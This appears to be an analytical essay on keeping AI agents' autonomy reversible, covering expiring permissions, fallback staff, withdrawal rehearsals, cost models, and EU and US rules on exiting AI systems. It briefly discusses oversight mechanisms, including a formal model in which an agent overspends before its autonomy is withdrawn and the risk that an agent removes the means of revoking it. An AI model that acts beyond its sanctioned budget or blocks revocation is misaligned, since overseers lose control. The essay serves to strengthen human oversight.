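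Texas now requires its sunset reviewers to ask, in their regular reviews, whether an agency uses AI systems, how it oversees them and how they affect its work. A legislature could use the answers to restrict an agency's AI, but most reviews are 12 years apart, so the agency may have depended on a system for a decade before reviewers ask about it. Reviewers also are not required to ask whether the agency could still do the work without the system.

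## What would keep autonomy reversible from the start?

By the time a permission comes up for renewal, it may already be too hard to withdraw. A company can avoid this by keeping permissions easy to withdraw from the day it installs the agent. Five measures would help.

| Measure | What the invoice company would do | How it makes withdrawal cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, short-lived permissions | Let the agent pay approved suppliers only, with access that lapses unless renewed | Less software comes to rely on the agent, and replacing its access becomes routine |
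| A tested step-down level | Keep a working mode in which the agent prepares payments and a clerk sends them | Suppliers' connections stay in use, and fewer payments are late |
| A maintained fallback | Keep a clerk in practice, or a second vendor ready | The company has fewer people to hire and train |
| Advance terms for integrators | Tell suppliers what may end and how much notice they will get | Suppliers keep another way of sending invoices |
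| Regular rehearsals | Process a day's invoices without the agent | Staff find hidden dependence while it is still cheap to fix |

Engineers have long used versions of these measures on certificates, phones and internet protocols, where some have worked better than others.

### Permissions that end by themselves

Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent's permissions should depend on what could go wrong. For routine, reversible work, the agent could have standing access. In healthcare or critical infrastructure, it would get access only for the task at hand, sometimes only after a person approved it. If it passed part of the task to another agent, it could pass on only the access that part required. The system would keep checking the agent and immediately cancel its access tokens, along with any it had passed on, if its reputation score fell suddenly or monitoring software flagged suspicious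 behaviour.

Narrow access makes autonomy easier to withdraw, mainly by limiting what people can build on the agent's work. Suppose the invoice agent can pay approved suppliers but cannot share its payment records. An analyst who wants a dashboard of those payments has to ask for separate access, so the company knows about the dashboard and can plan for it when withdrawing the agent's autonomy.

Automatic cancellation does less to make autonomy revocable in practice, because somebody still has to pay the invoices. The framework is also only a proposal, so it provides no evidence of what withdrawal would cost.

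### Frequent expiry becomes automatic renewal

Website certificates are an example of permissions becoming very short-lived. In April 2025 the certificate industry agreed to cut their maximum lifetime from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records that 25 certificate issuers voted in favour, five abstained and none objected. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, which voted as makers of browsers and similar software, were also in favour.

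One reason for the change was that revocation is unreliable. The issuer has to cancel the certificate and publish the cancellation, and the visitor's browser has to look it up, which can be slow or fail. Issuers also sometimes revoke late, as DigiCert's five-day delay showed. Expiry only requires the browser to compare two dates. A faulty certificate that nobody revokes can remain valid for up to 398 days under the old limit, but no more than 47 under the new one.

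Shorter lifetimes also encourage people to automate renewal. Let's Encrypt, a free certificate issuer, has offered 90-day certificates since 2015. According to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, it chose a period short enough to encourage automation but long enough to manage by hand. It already offers six-day certificates and will move from 90 days to 45 by February 2028. Its *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* advises against manual renewal and suggests renewing about two-thirds of the way through a certificate's life, which is about once a month for a 45-day certificate.

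Most customers with automatic renewal will not have to change anything. Let's Encrypt is helping to standardise a method for those who find automation difficult. The customer adds one record to the internet's address directory, and software can then renew the certificate each time without anyone changing the record.

Automatic renewal preserves people's ability to replace a website's security certificate. A website whose software installs a new one every month can also move to a safer form of encryption without a special project. But nobody reconsiders whether the website should have a certificate at all. The software checks only that the applicant still controls the web address, which is enough for most certificates because that control is the main thing they certify. An automatic check would not be enough to renew an AI agent's permissions, because software cannot as easily check whether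 the agent pays suppliers correctly or whether the company could manage without it.

A company that gave its agents very short permissions would probably automate renewal. If it had 200 permissions that each lasted 30 days, it would face about 2,400 renewals a year, which would take 800 hours at 20 minutes each. A manager would soon ask someone to write a program that renewed them all, and no agent would then lose autonomy when its permission expired.

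The company could avoid this by separating the token from the permission behind it. The token might last a day and renew automatically, while the permission might last six months and end unless a person renewed it after reviewing evidence. Once the permission ended, the system would stop issuing tokens, and any copy someone had forgotten to cancel would stop working within a day.

### Permissions that nobody uses

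If someone doesn't use an app for a few months, Android resets the app's access to things like the camera or location, and the user has to grant it again. Google introduced this feature in Android 11. In *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices*, Visontay and Jiang (2021) announced that Google would extend it to phones running versions as old as Android 6.

These withdrawals cause little disruption because hardly anyone relies on the access they remove. Android Developers' *App hibernation* explains that an app the user never opens still counts as in use if another app calls on it, as happens with password managers. Apps that employers install on work profiles are exempt, and any app can prompt its user to turn hibernation off.

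A similar rule would help a company remove permissions it had granted for a trial and forgotten, before anyone built anything that depended on them. It would never affect the invoice agent's permission to make payments, because the agent uses it every day.

### A lower level that still works

Lowering its agent's level of autonomy would cost the invoice company much less than switching the agent off, provided the lower level worked. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a system that would choose such a level automatically, based on the idea that an agent should have only as much authority as current evidence supports. Even genuine evidence may not apply to the present situation.

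For example, a company might test a trading agent in calm markets and then let it trade alone. If the market becomes turbulent, the test results are still accurate, but they provide little evidence of how the agent will behave now. The system could then limit the size of the agent's trades, require a person to approve them, or restrict the agent to making recommendations, even though the agent itself had not changed. If calm returned or new tests covered turbulent markets, the system could restore some authority, up to a ceiling set by the person responsible.

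The design also covers actions that have been approved but not yet carried out. Each time the agent's authority changes, the system gives the new state a higher number. Suppose the agent queues a trade that was approved under state 41, and a cut in its authority then starts state 42. When the trade reaches the front of the queue, the system rejects it because the approval is out of date. Without this check, an invoice agent could keep paying queued bills after the company had gone back to requiring human approval.

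This would make automatic renewal more meaningful, because the agent would keep its autonomy only while the evidence applied. If the invoice company had tested its agent on domestic suppliers and then bought a foreign business, the system could send the new suppliers' invoices to a clerk and let the agent keep paying the others. Someone would first have to record which conditions each test depended on, and the system could respond only to changes it detected.

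Shajari tested a prototype in controlled scenarios with a simulated broker. The prototype reduced and restored the agent's authority, ignored irrelevant changes and rejected out-of-date trades. The tests covered only trading and involved no real market. They also could not show whether a company would have enough people to approve trades once the agent could no longer make them alone.

A supervisor must also be able to order a step-down without the agents' consent. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, proves when this is possible in a mathematical model of a team of AI agents. In the model, giving an agent more autonomy requires agreement from the whole team. The supervisor can take autonomy away alone under three conditions:

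- The change does not give any agent more autonomy.
- It leaves the record of what the supervisor last signed unchanged.
- The supervisor's own decision rule accepts it.

The last condition can fail if the supervisor is itself a program. Suppose its rule is never to change permissions while a payment is pending. If the agent always has a payment pending, the supervisor can never withdraw anything. Gopinath notes that designers who want to guarantee withdrawal must either prove that the supervisor's rule always allows it or add a separate override. They must also ensure that no agent can remove every means of revoking its authority.

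The model also shows that withdrawing autonomy does not undo what an agent has already done. In one example, two agents share a budget of 10, and the supervisor signs only plans that spend 5 or less. The first agent spends 2, and the supervisor signs this and gives the second agent autonomy. The second agent then spends 6 without asking, which the budget allows. After the supervisor withdraws the second agent's autonomy, the team has still spent 8, more than the supervisor would have signed.

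Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified these results. They hold for the model, and Gopinath does not claim to have built a system that matches it. In a real company, an agent might have a second way to make payments that the designers left out of the model.

### People or a second vendor

Someone who steps in only when an agent fails gets little practice and faces the hardest cases. Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving people work that an agent could do more efficiently, so they keep their skills.

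Suppose the invoice company receives 1,000 invoices a month and a clerk needs 15 minutes for each. At $40 an hour, processing them all by hand would take 250 hours and cost $10,000, which is what the agent saves. If a clerk handled 100 of them, the company would spend $1,000 a month to keep that person in practice. Those 100 should be chosen at random, because a clerk who saw only easy invoices would not learn to deal with the others. One clerk could not take over all the invoices, though, because 250 hours a month is about one and a half full-time jobs. The company would also have to know who else could help and who would do their usual work.

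A second vendor could take over faster if it were already set up. The Pentagon needed seven months to replace Claude partly because it had to approve and connect the alternatives first. Tomašev and colleagues describe contracts that name a backup agent in advance and automatically give it the task and the payment if the original agent fails to prove its progress by a deadline.

A backup agent protects the company if its vendor fails or raises prices, but it is less useful if the company no longer trusts AI to do the work alone. The two agents may also share a weakness, especially if they run on the same model. Gopinath makes the general point that a fallback is not safe if it depends on the same assumption that has just failed. If the first agent has been paying forged invoices because they looked genuine, the second may pay them as well. A clerk who phones the supplier to check would be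 a better fallback.

### Telling integrators what may end

Suppliers will prepare for withdrawal only if they know it could happen. The invoice company could tell them that its agent may stop accepting invoices directly with 30 days' notice, or immediately in an emergency, and that it will always accept invoices by email. *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (Thomson and Pauly, 2021) makes a similar recommendation for internet protocols, the sets of rules that computers follow to exchange data. It advises designers to document which features of a protocol will never change, because this helps people identify those that might.

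Written terms achieve little if nobody acts on them. The 24-hour deadline that DigiCert missed has been in the industry's requirements since the first version. It implies that every customer should be able to replace a certificate within a day, but the CA/Browser Forum concedes that customers' practices have not always reflected this.

The industry handled the shorter certificate lifetimes better by announcing all the stages at once, nearly four years before the last one takes effect. DigiCert left itself a margin by limiting certificates to 199 days starting in February 2026, about three weeks before the 200-day limit took effect. Let's Encrypt let customers try 45-day certificates from May 2026, almost two years before they become the default. An AI company could similarly offer a lower level of autonomy as an option long before making it compulsory, so customers could find out what would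 break.

Customers who rely on an intermediary may get different dates from those in a public schedule. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Lifespan reduction for TLS certificates* (2025) tells staff to expect a 90-day limit from 31 December 2026, more than two months before the industry's 100-day limit takes effect, because of how the university's certificate supplier is applying a Google Chrome policy. A supplier that connects to the invoice agent through another company's software would likewise need notice from that company.

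Written terms can only do so much because, under Hyrum's law, a system with enough users will have some who depend on each of its observable behaviors, whatever the terms promise. *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of Google's book on running reliable systems, therefore suggests that operators sometimes slow a service down or design it to be no faster when demand is low.

If the invoice agent waited a few hours before confirming each invoice, suppliers would not come to expect an answer within a minute, but the company would lose the $8,000 a month in discounts that the agent's speed earned in the earlier example. That is more than all five measures would cost together, so the company would do better to take the discounts and leave them out of its budget.

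### Rehearsing withdrawal

Google has deliberately switched off one of its own services to stop people from relying on it too much. The service, Chubby, helps programs on many machines coordinate, for example by agreeing which machine is in charge. The worldwide version failed so rarely that other teams built software that could not work without it. When it did fail, their services failed too, sometimes in ways the public noticed.

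Google responded with planned outages. If real failures in a quarter had not used up the downtime its reliability target allowed, engineers took Chubby offline on purpose. A team whose new software depended on Chubby would soon discover the dependency, while the software was still easy to change.

These outages test whether software can survive a short interruption. A service with a target of 99.99% availability can be down for about 13 minutes in a 90-day quarter. The invoice company would learn almost nothing from switching its agent off for 13 minutes, because the invoices could wait. Even in a day-long rehearsal, staff might leave the difficult ones for the agent to handle the next morning. The company should therefore count how many invoices staff pay themselves, and sometimes run a week-long rehearsal.

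Google could also impose the outages because it employed the people who depended on Chubby. The invoice company cannot order its suppliers to take part in a rehearsal, so it would have to require participation in its terms or start with the few suppliers that agreed.

Rehearsing the withdrawal of autonomy matters because the procedure can stop working if nobody uses it. Thomson and Pauly describe a similar problem in internet protocols, where "mechanisms that aren't used are the ones that fail most often." Many protocols have a built-in way to add features later, but programmers who never see it used may write software that can't handle it. Nobody notices until someone tries to add a feature and connections fail.

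Every email starts with a list of labelled fields. People have added new kinds of field so regularly that email software now ignores any it doesn't recognise. The design has shortcomings, but adding another field rarely causes trouble. The protocol version number at the start of every internet data packet was much less useful. When engineers introduced a new version, IPv6, they couldn't rely on that number to identify it and had to use a different label on local networks.

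If designers have no new features to add, they can use a technique called grease. A program occasionally offers meaningless options, chosen at random from a set that will never have a real use. Properly written software ignores them, while faulty software fails early enough for someone to repair it. A program can also switch off a nonessential feature to see whether other programs can cope without it.

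Thomson and Pauly caution that grease exercises only a small part of the mechanism. It has exposed faults in some cases, but they consider its wider value unproven. A company could make the same mistake by sending a clerk one test invoice a month, which would confirm that the approval button worked but not that the clerk could process 50 invoices in a day.

Restoring a lost ability can be much harder than maintaining it. Engineers extended the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, but some servers could not handle the extension. Other operators worked around this by turning the extension off for those servers, which gave the servers' owners little reason to fix them. In 2019 operators removed the workaround together. According to Thomson and Pauly, this took enormous coordination, and most people could no longer reach the few servers that were still faulty.

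### What the measures would cost the invoice company

Suppose the invoice company adopts all five measures for $3,000 a month, or $108,000 over three years. Each month it spends $1,000 on the clerk's processing of invoices by hand, $800 on rehearsals, $700 on maintaining the step-down mode and the email channel, and $500 on managing permissions and suppliers' terms.

In return, the withdrawal cost falls from $600,000 to $100,000. The breakdown is invented, like the earlier one.

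| | Without the measures | With the measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and training people to check invoices | $150,000 | $20,000 |
| Rebuilding software and suppliers' connections | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| Late fees and lost discounts during the change | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Customers who leave because of the disruption | $150,000 | $20,000 |
| Withdrawal cost (*W*) | $600,000 | $100,000 |

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely the company is to need to withdraw the AI's autonomy. If the chance is 10% each year, the chance over three years is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Multiplying this by the $500,000 difference gives an average saving of about $135,000.

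| Yearly chance of needing withdrawal | Chance within three years | Average saving | Average result after paying $108,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | $71,000 | Loses $37,000 |
| 7.8% | 22% | $108,000 | Breaks even |
| 10% | 27% | $135,000 | Gains $27,000 |

The calculation ignores discounting and assumes that withdrawal would cost $600,000 from the start, although the cost in the earlier example took two years to reach that figure. Suppose the company can withdraw only at the end of a year, and that withdrawal without the measures costs $200,000 after the first year and $600,000 after the second or third. At a 10% yearly chance, the average saving then falls to $95,500, slightly less than the measures cost. But the cost of withdrawal might keep rising in the third year, which would make the measures more valuable.

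The company also saves the full $500,000 only if it has to withdraw the agent whatever the cost, for example because a security flaw makes it unusable. If the agent instead causes $13,000 of harm a month, and the discount rate is 1% a month, the company would keep it without the measures and accept a loss worth $300,000 today. With the measures, it would pay $100,000 to withdraw the agent and be $200,000 better off. The measures lower the harm at which the company would withdraw the agent from $16,000 a month to $11,000.

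Preparation can also make a marginal agent not worth installing. If the agent is likely to cause $8,000 of harm a month, its $10,000 benefit justifies installing it, but the measures reduce that benefit to $7,000, which is less than the likely harm.

The company does not need to pay for every safeguard. Supplier terms are cheap to write, but only before suppliers build their connections, so the company might start with those and with narrow permissions, then spend more on rehearsals as it relies more on the AI. Keeping the clerk in practice should not come last, because it is easier than finding a skilled person after two years.

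### Why companies may not pay for reversibility

At a 5% yearly chance of needing withdrawal, the invoice company would pay the full $108,000 for the measures and save only $71,000 on average, so it has a financial reason to refuse them. But suppose the measures would also spare its suppliers $400,000 if withdrawal became necessary, through fewer rushed software changes and less harm while the company struggled to stop the agent. This is worth another $57,000 on average, which brings the combined saving to $128,000, more than the measures cost.

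The suppliers could offer to share the expense, since $57,000 would more than cover the company's expected loss of $37,000. But there are hundreds of suppliers, and each would prefer that the others pay. They may also not know how much they would lose, because only the company knows how well it has prepared.

Competition discourages companies from preparing to withdraw autonomy, even when preparing saves money on average. If the yearly chance of needing withdrawal is 10%, a company that skips the measures has a 73% chance of not needing it within three years. It will then have saved $108,000 compared with a rival that prepared, which it can use to cut prices or buy more AI. Customers may also think it is better run, because they cannot easily tell whether a company prepared or was lucky.

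Tomašev and colleagues expect a similar problem in markets where agents compete for work, since an agent that skips expensive safety checks can offer a lower price or a faster result. They propose "safety floors", which would make certain checks compulsory for tasks such as financial transactions. A legal duty to plan an exit has a similar commercial justification, because if every competitor had to keep a fallback and rehearse its use, none could gain an advantage by not doing so.

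A compulsory minimum could be harder on small companies. A business with 100 invoices a month would save about $1,000 with an agent and could not spend $3,000 preparing to lose it. Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety could become a luxury good and want a basic level of reliability for every user. A cheaper version might be enough for this business. The owner could pay ten invoices a month by hand, which would take two and a half hours, and ask suppliers to keep accepting email.

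## Can law require a way back before launch?

Companies may not prepare for withdrawal voluntarily, but lawmakers could require them to. Several European and American rules already do part of this. Most give customers the right to leave a supplier, or give authorities the power to remove a product from the market. The EU's rules for financial firms go further and require these firms to test their plans for leaving a supplier.

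### Exit plans for banks

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers the digital services they buy, which would normally include an AI agent rented from a vendor.

If a service supports a critical or important function, the firm needs an exit strategy. The clause, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 28.8*, requires the strategy to account for risks such as the supplier failing, the service getting worse or the contract ending. According to Orbiq's *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026), leaving must not damage the firm's business, its compliance with regulation, or the continuity and quality of its services.

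The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) requires a firm to write an exit plan for each such contract, then review and test it periodically. The plan must be "realistic, feasible, based on plausible scenarios and reasonable assumptions", and its timetable must fit the contract's termination terms. If a vendor can leave with 90 days' notice, a bank cannot rely on a plan that takes 220 days, which is how long the Pentagon's replacement of Claude took.

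The firm must also assess the risks before it signs, and keep staff with the skills to oversee the contract. But those staff may not be able to do the supplier's work themselves. For example, an employee who can judge whether a fraud-detection service meets its targets may not be able to check payments by hand.

DORA comes closest to making autonomy revocable in practice, but it deals with leaving a supplier rather than reducing an agent's autonomy. A bank could comply by lining up a second agent that approves loans with just as little supervision. If the bank then decided that no agent should approve loans alone, its exit plan would be of little use. The detailed rules also don't specify how often to test a plan, what counts as a test, or whether the first test must come before launch. A bank might therefore test its plan by moving real work to the fallback for a week, or just by discussing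 the plan in a meeting.

### What supervisors have found

There is little public evidence on how good these plans are. Finextra's *ECB to focus attention on bank outsourcing* quotes the European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, recommending "adequate exit strategies" as one remedy for weaknesses in outsourcing. The article is undated and gives no figures for how many banks lacked them, so it can't show whether DORA has improved these plans.

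The European Central Bank's *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* (2025) warns of a heightened risk of sudden and severe disruptions. According to a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, supervisors will follow up with banks that have material shortcomings in technology outsourcing, inspect how banks manage outside suppliers, and examine how well banks could handle disruptions to cloud services. These inspections may produce better evidence.

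Copla, a compliance vendor, argues that firms often mistake the right to terminate a service for the ability to leave it. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* reports Copla's view that a service can be "perfectly terminable on paper" while the firm remains stuck in practice. Copla benefits when firms doubt their own plans, but Alegeus found the same gap between formal and effective revocability when it had 24 hours to replace its certificates.

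Even if each bank tests its plan honestly, the tests could miss a shared weakness. Suppose 20 banks use the same AI vendor and all name the same backup vendor. Each bank tests its plan on a different weekend and succeeds. If the main vendor fails, all 20 switch at once, and the backup may not have enough computing power for them. A supervisor that collects the plans could notice this problem, which a single bank probably could not see.

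### The right to switch cloud suppliers

The EU Data Act covers a much wider range of customers. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) concludes that most suppliers of online software and cloud computing must let customers switch, even if their contract sets a minimum period. This also applies to contracts signed before 12 September 2025, when the Act began to apply.

A supplier can require at most two months' notice of a switch. A transition period follows, usually of 30 days, though the law firm Deloitte Legal notes that it can last up to seven months in exceptional cases. Switching can therefore take about three months, or nine in an exceptional case. The customer then has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data, under the contract terms reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm. The customer may also move the work to its own computers, according to the text published by the law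 firm Hannes Snellman.

From 12 January 2027, suppliers may not charge for switching. They can still charge a penalty for ending a contract early if they disclosed it before the customer signed.

These rules would not help the invoice company much, because none of its $600,000 withdrawal cost is a fee paid to the AI vendor. Being able to export its data might make rebuilding its software cheaper. But suppliers can withhold some data about how their service works internally to protect trade secrets, and a vendor might try to apply this exception to parts of the agent's set-up.

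### When American agencies must stop

In the United States, the White House budget office sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI. A memo by its director, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21; Vought, 2025), requires minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to public services. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the safeguards. If a use does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" it.

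Agencies must also have a plan to stop using high-impact AI that performs badly. The requirement applies to the use of AI itself, so switching to another vendor's system with the same fault would not be enough. However, the memo does not require agencies to test the plan, and it requires a fail-safe only "when practicable".

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second ground is easier to meet the more an agency depends on the AI. An agency that kept no trained staff to fall back on could more easily argue that stopping the AI would interrupt essential work. The officer must recertify each waiver every year and can revoke it at any time. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that agencies must now disclose waivers publicly, so outsiders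 can at least see which ones keep being renewed.

The memo requires agencies to offer timely human review, where appropriate, to people affected by an AI-assisted decision. Agencies therefore need employees who can decide at least some cases themselves, and doing these reviews may keep those employees in practice, as handling a tenth of the invoices would for the invoice company's clerk. But the memo does not cover AI in national security systems, so it would not have required a fallback for Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks.

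Its provisions on suppliers are weaker. Agencies "should consider" contract terms that prevent vendor lock-in, and the memo encourages them to prefer products that work with other suppliers' systems. A companion memo on buying AI, M-25-22, requires contracts that let agencies regularly monitor a system's performance and risks, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. Monitoring can show an agency that it needs to withdraw a system, but the agency would still need someone to take over the work.

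### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act deals more directly with autonomy. Under Article 14, makers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can override the output, decide not to use the system, or halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar control. Oversight must match the system's risks, context and level of autonomy. The people overseeing a system must also be able to stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much.

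A safe halt would still leave the invoice company with bills to pay.

The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. A company therefore cannot give the system more autonomy by removing the approval step when staff get bored with it, so it never has to restore that step. The two people could still confirm matches without looking closely.

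Under *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform the businesses using it. The article does not give those businesses time to prepare, so, like DigiCert's customers, they could learn of the problem and lose the service within a day. Under *Article 83*, national authorities can also restrict or recall a system if the provider does not fix formal faults, such as missing documents, in time.

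Neither Article 14 nor Article 20 applies yet. They were due to take effect for many systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The official explanation is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

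Systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. A vendor that launches a hiring agent in November 2027 will therefore not have to meet Article 14 until it significantly changes the agent's design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption covers the systems that customers have had longest to build their work around.

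The start date for the European Commission's powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, did not change. The Commission's AI Office took on its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology publication. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can first discuss the problem with the provider and make any safeguards the provider promises binding.

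A recall would affect every business whose agents run on the model, including many that had done nothing wrong. The more of them lack a fallback, the more harm the Commission would cause by using its recall power, and the longer it might wait to use it. The Act does not require those businesses to prepare for a recall.

| Rule | Revocability it secures | What it concerns | Who tests the way back | Status in December 2026 |
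|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Effective, if tests are realistic | The supplier | The financial firm, and supervisors can inspect | Applies |
| Data Act | Formal, with some help in moving | The supplier | Nobody has to | Applies; switching charges end on 12 January 2027 |
| M-25-21 | Mostly formal | The use of AI for a task | Nobody has to | Applies, except to national security systems |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Formal | The level of autonomy | Assessment covers the controls, not the customer's fallback | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
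| AI Act, Article 20 | Formal | The product | Nobody has to | Postponed to the same dates |
| AI Act, Article 93 | Formal | The model | Nobody has to | Applies since August 2026 |

If the invoice company were in the EU, only the Data Act would clearly help it. The company is not a financial firm, and the AI Act does not list paying suppliers as a high-risk use.

### The case against a legal duty

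A general duty to prepare could produce little more than paperwork. A company can buy a template plan, fill it in and file it without finding out whether anyone could do the agent's work. Inspectors can check a document much faster than they can watch a company operate without its AI, so they may check only the document. The plan could even make managers more willing to grant autonomy by giving them a false sense of security.

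The fixed cost of writing and testing a plan would also burden small firms most, such as the business with 100 invoices a month. DORA's detailed rules reduce this problem by taking a firm's size into account and letting firms that share a supplier pool their audits and technical tests. Pooling could work for exit tests too, though each firm would still need to know whether its own staff could cope with an exit.

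A duty to prepare before launch could delay useful systems. Three months of waiting would cost the invoice company up to $30,000 in savings. It might also prolong a more dangerous way of working, since Anthropic's automatic check caught more harmful commands than the manual approvals it replaced. Even well-prepared companies would have to wait if they needed to pass an official exit test before launch and officials were as late with the test as they were with the AI Act's standards.

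M-25-21 exempts pilot programmes of limited scale and duration from the minimum safeguards if the chief AI officer certifies them. A similar exemption could let a company try an agent on 50 invoices before proving that it could manage without the agent. The exemption would need a firm end date, because a pilot that nobody ends can become the normal way of working.

### The case for a common rule

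A legal duty to prepare for withdrawal before launch would remove the advantage a company gains over its rivals by not preparing, much as the firms in the two-firm game solve their problem by withdrawing together. It would also protect the suppliers and customers who share the harm from a badly prepared withdrawal.

Enforcement has to make being unprepared for withdrawal more expensive than preparing for it. When the yearly chance of needing to withdraw autonomy is 5%, the invoice company gains an average of $37,000 over three years by skipping the five measures that keep autonomy reversible. If inspectors check one company in ten during that time, the fine for being unprepared must be more than $370,000 to make skipping the measures unprofitable on average. If they check half of all companies, a fine of just over $74,000 is enough. Frequent, simple inspections may therefore be fairer than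 rare ones with fines that could ruin a small business.

A national rule cannot remove foreign competition, and governments feel that competition too. Vought's memo sets safeguards but also orders faster adoption of AI, citing the goal of American dominance in the technology. A government with that goal may hesitate to impose a burden that foreign companies avoid. A rule for a sector such as banking is easier to defend, because regulators already license and inspect banks.

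Such a rule could combine DORA's tests with Article 14's provisions on autonomy. Before letting an agent act alone on critical work, a company would have to show that its staff could do that work with the agent's autonomy reduced or removed. In a week without the agent, the invoice company's staff would have to pay about 230 invoices by hand, which would take nearly 60 hours.

The company would pass this test easily at launch, because its clerks had been paying invoices by hand the week before. Repeating the test two years later would reveal much more, so the law would have to require companies to keep repeating it for as long as the agent had its autonomy.
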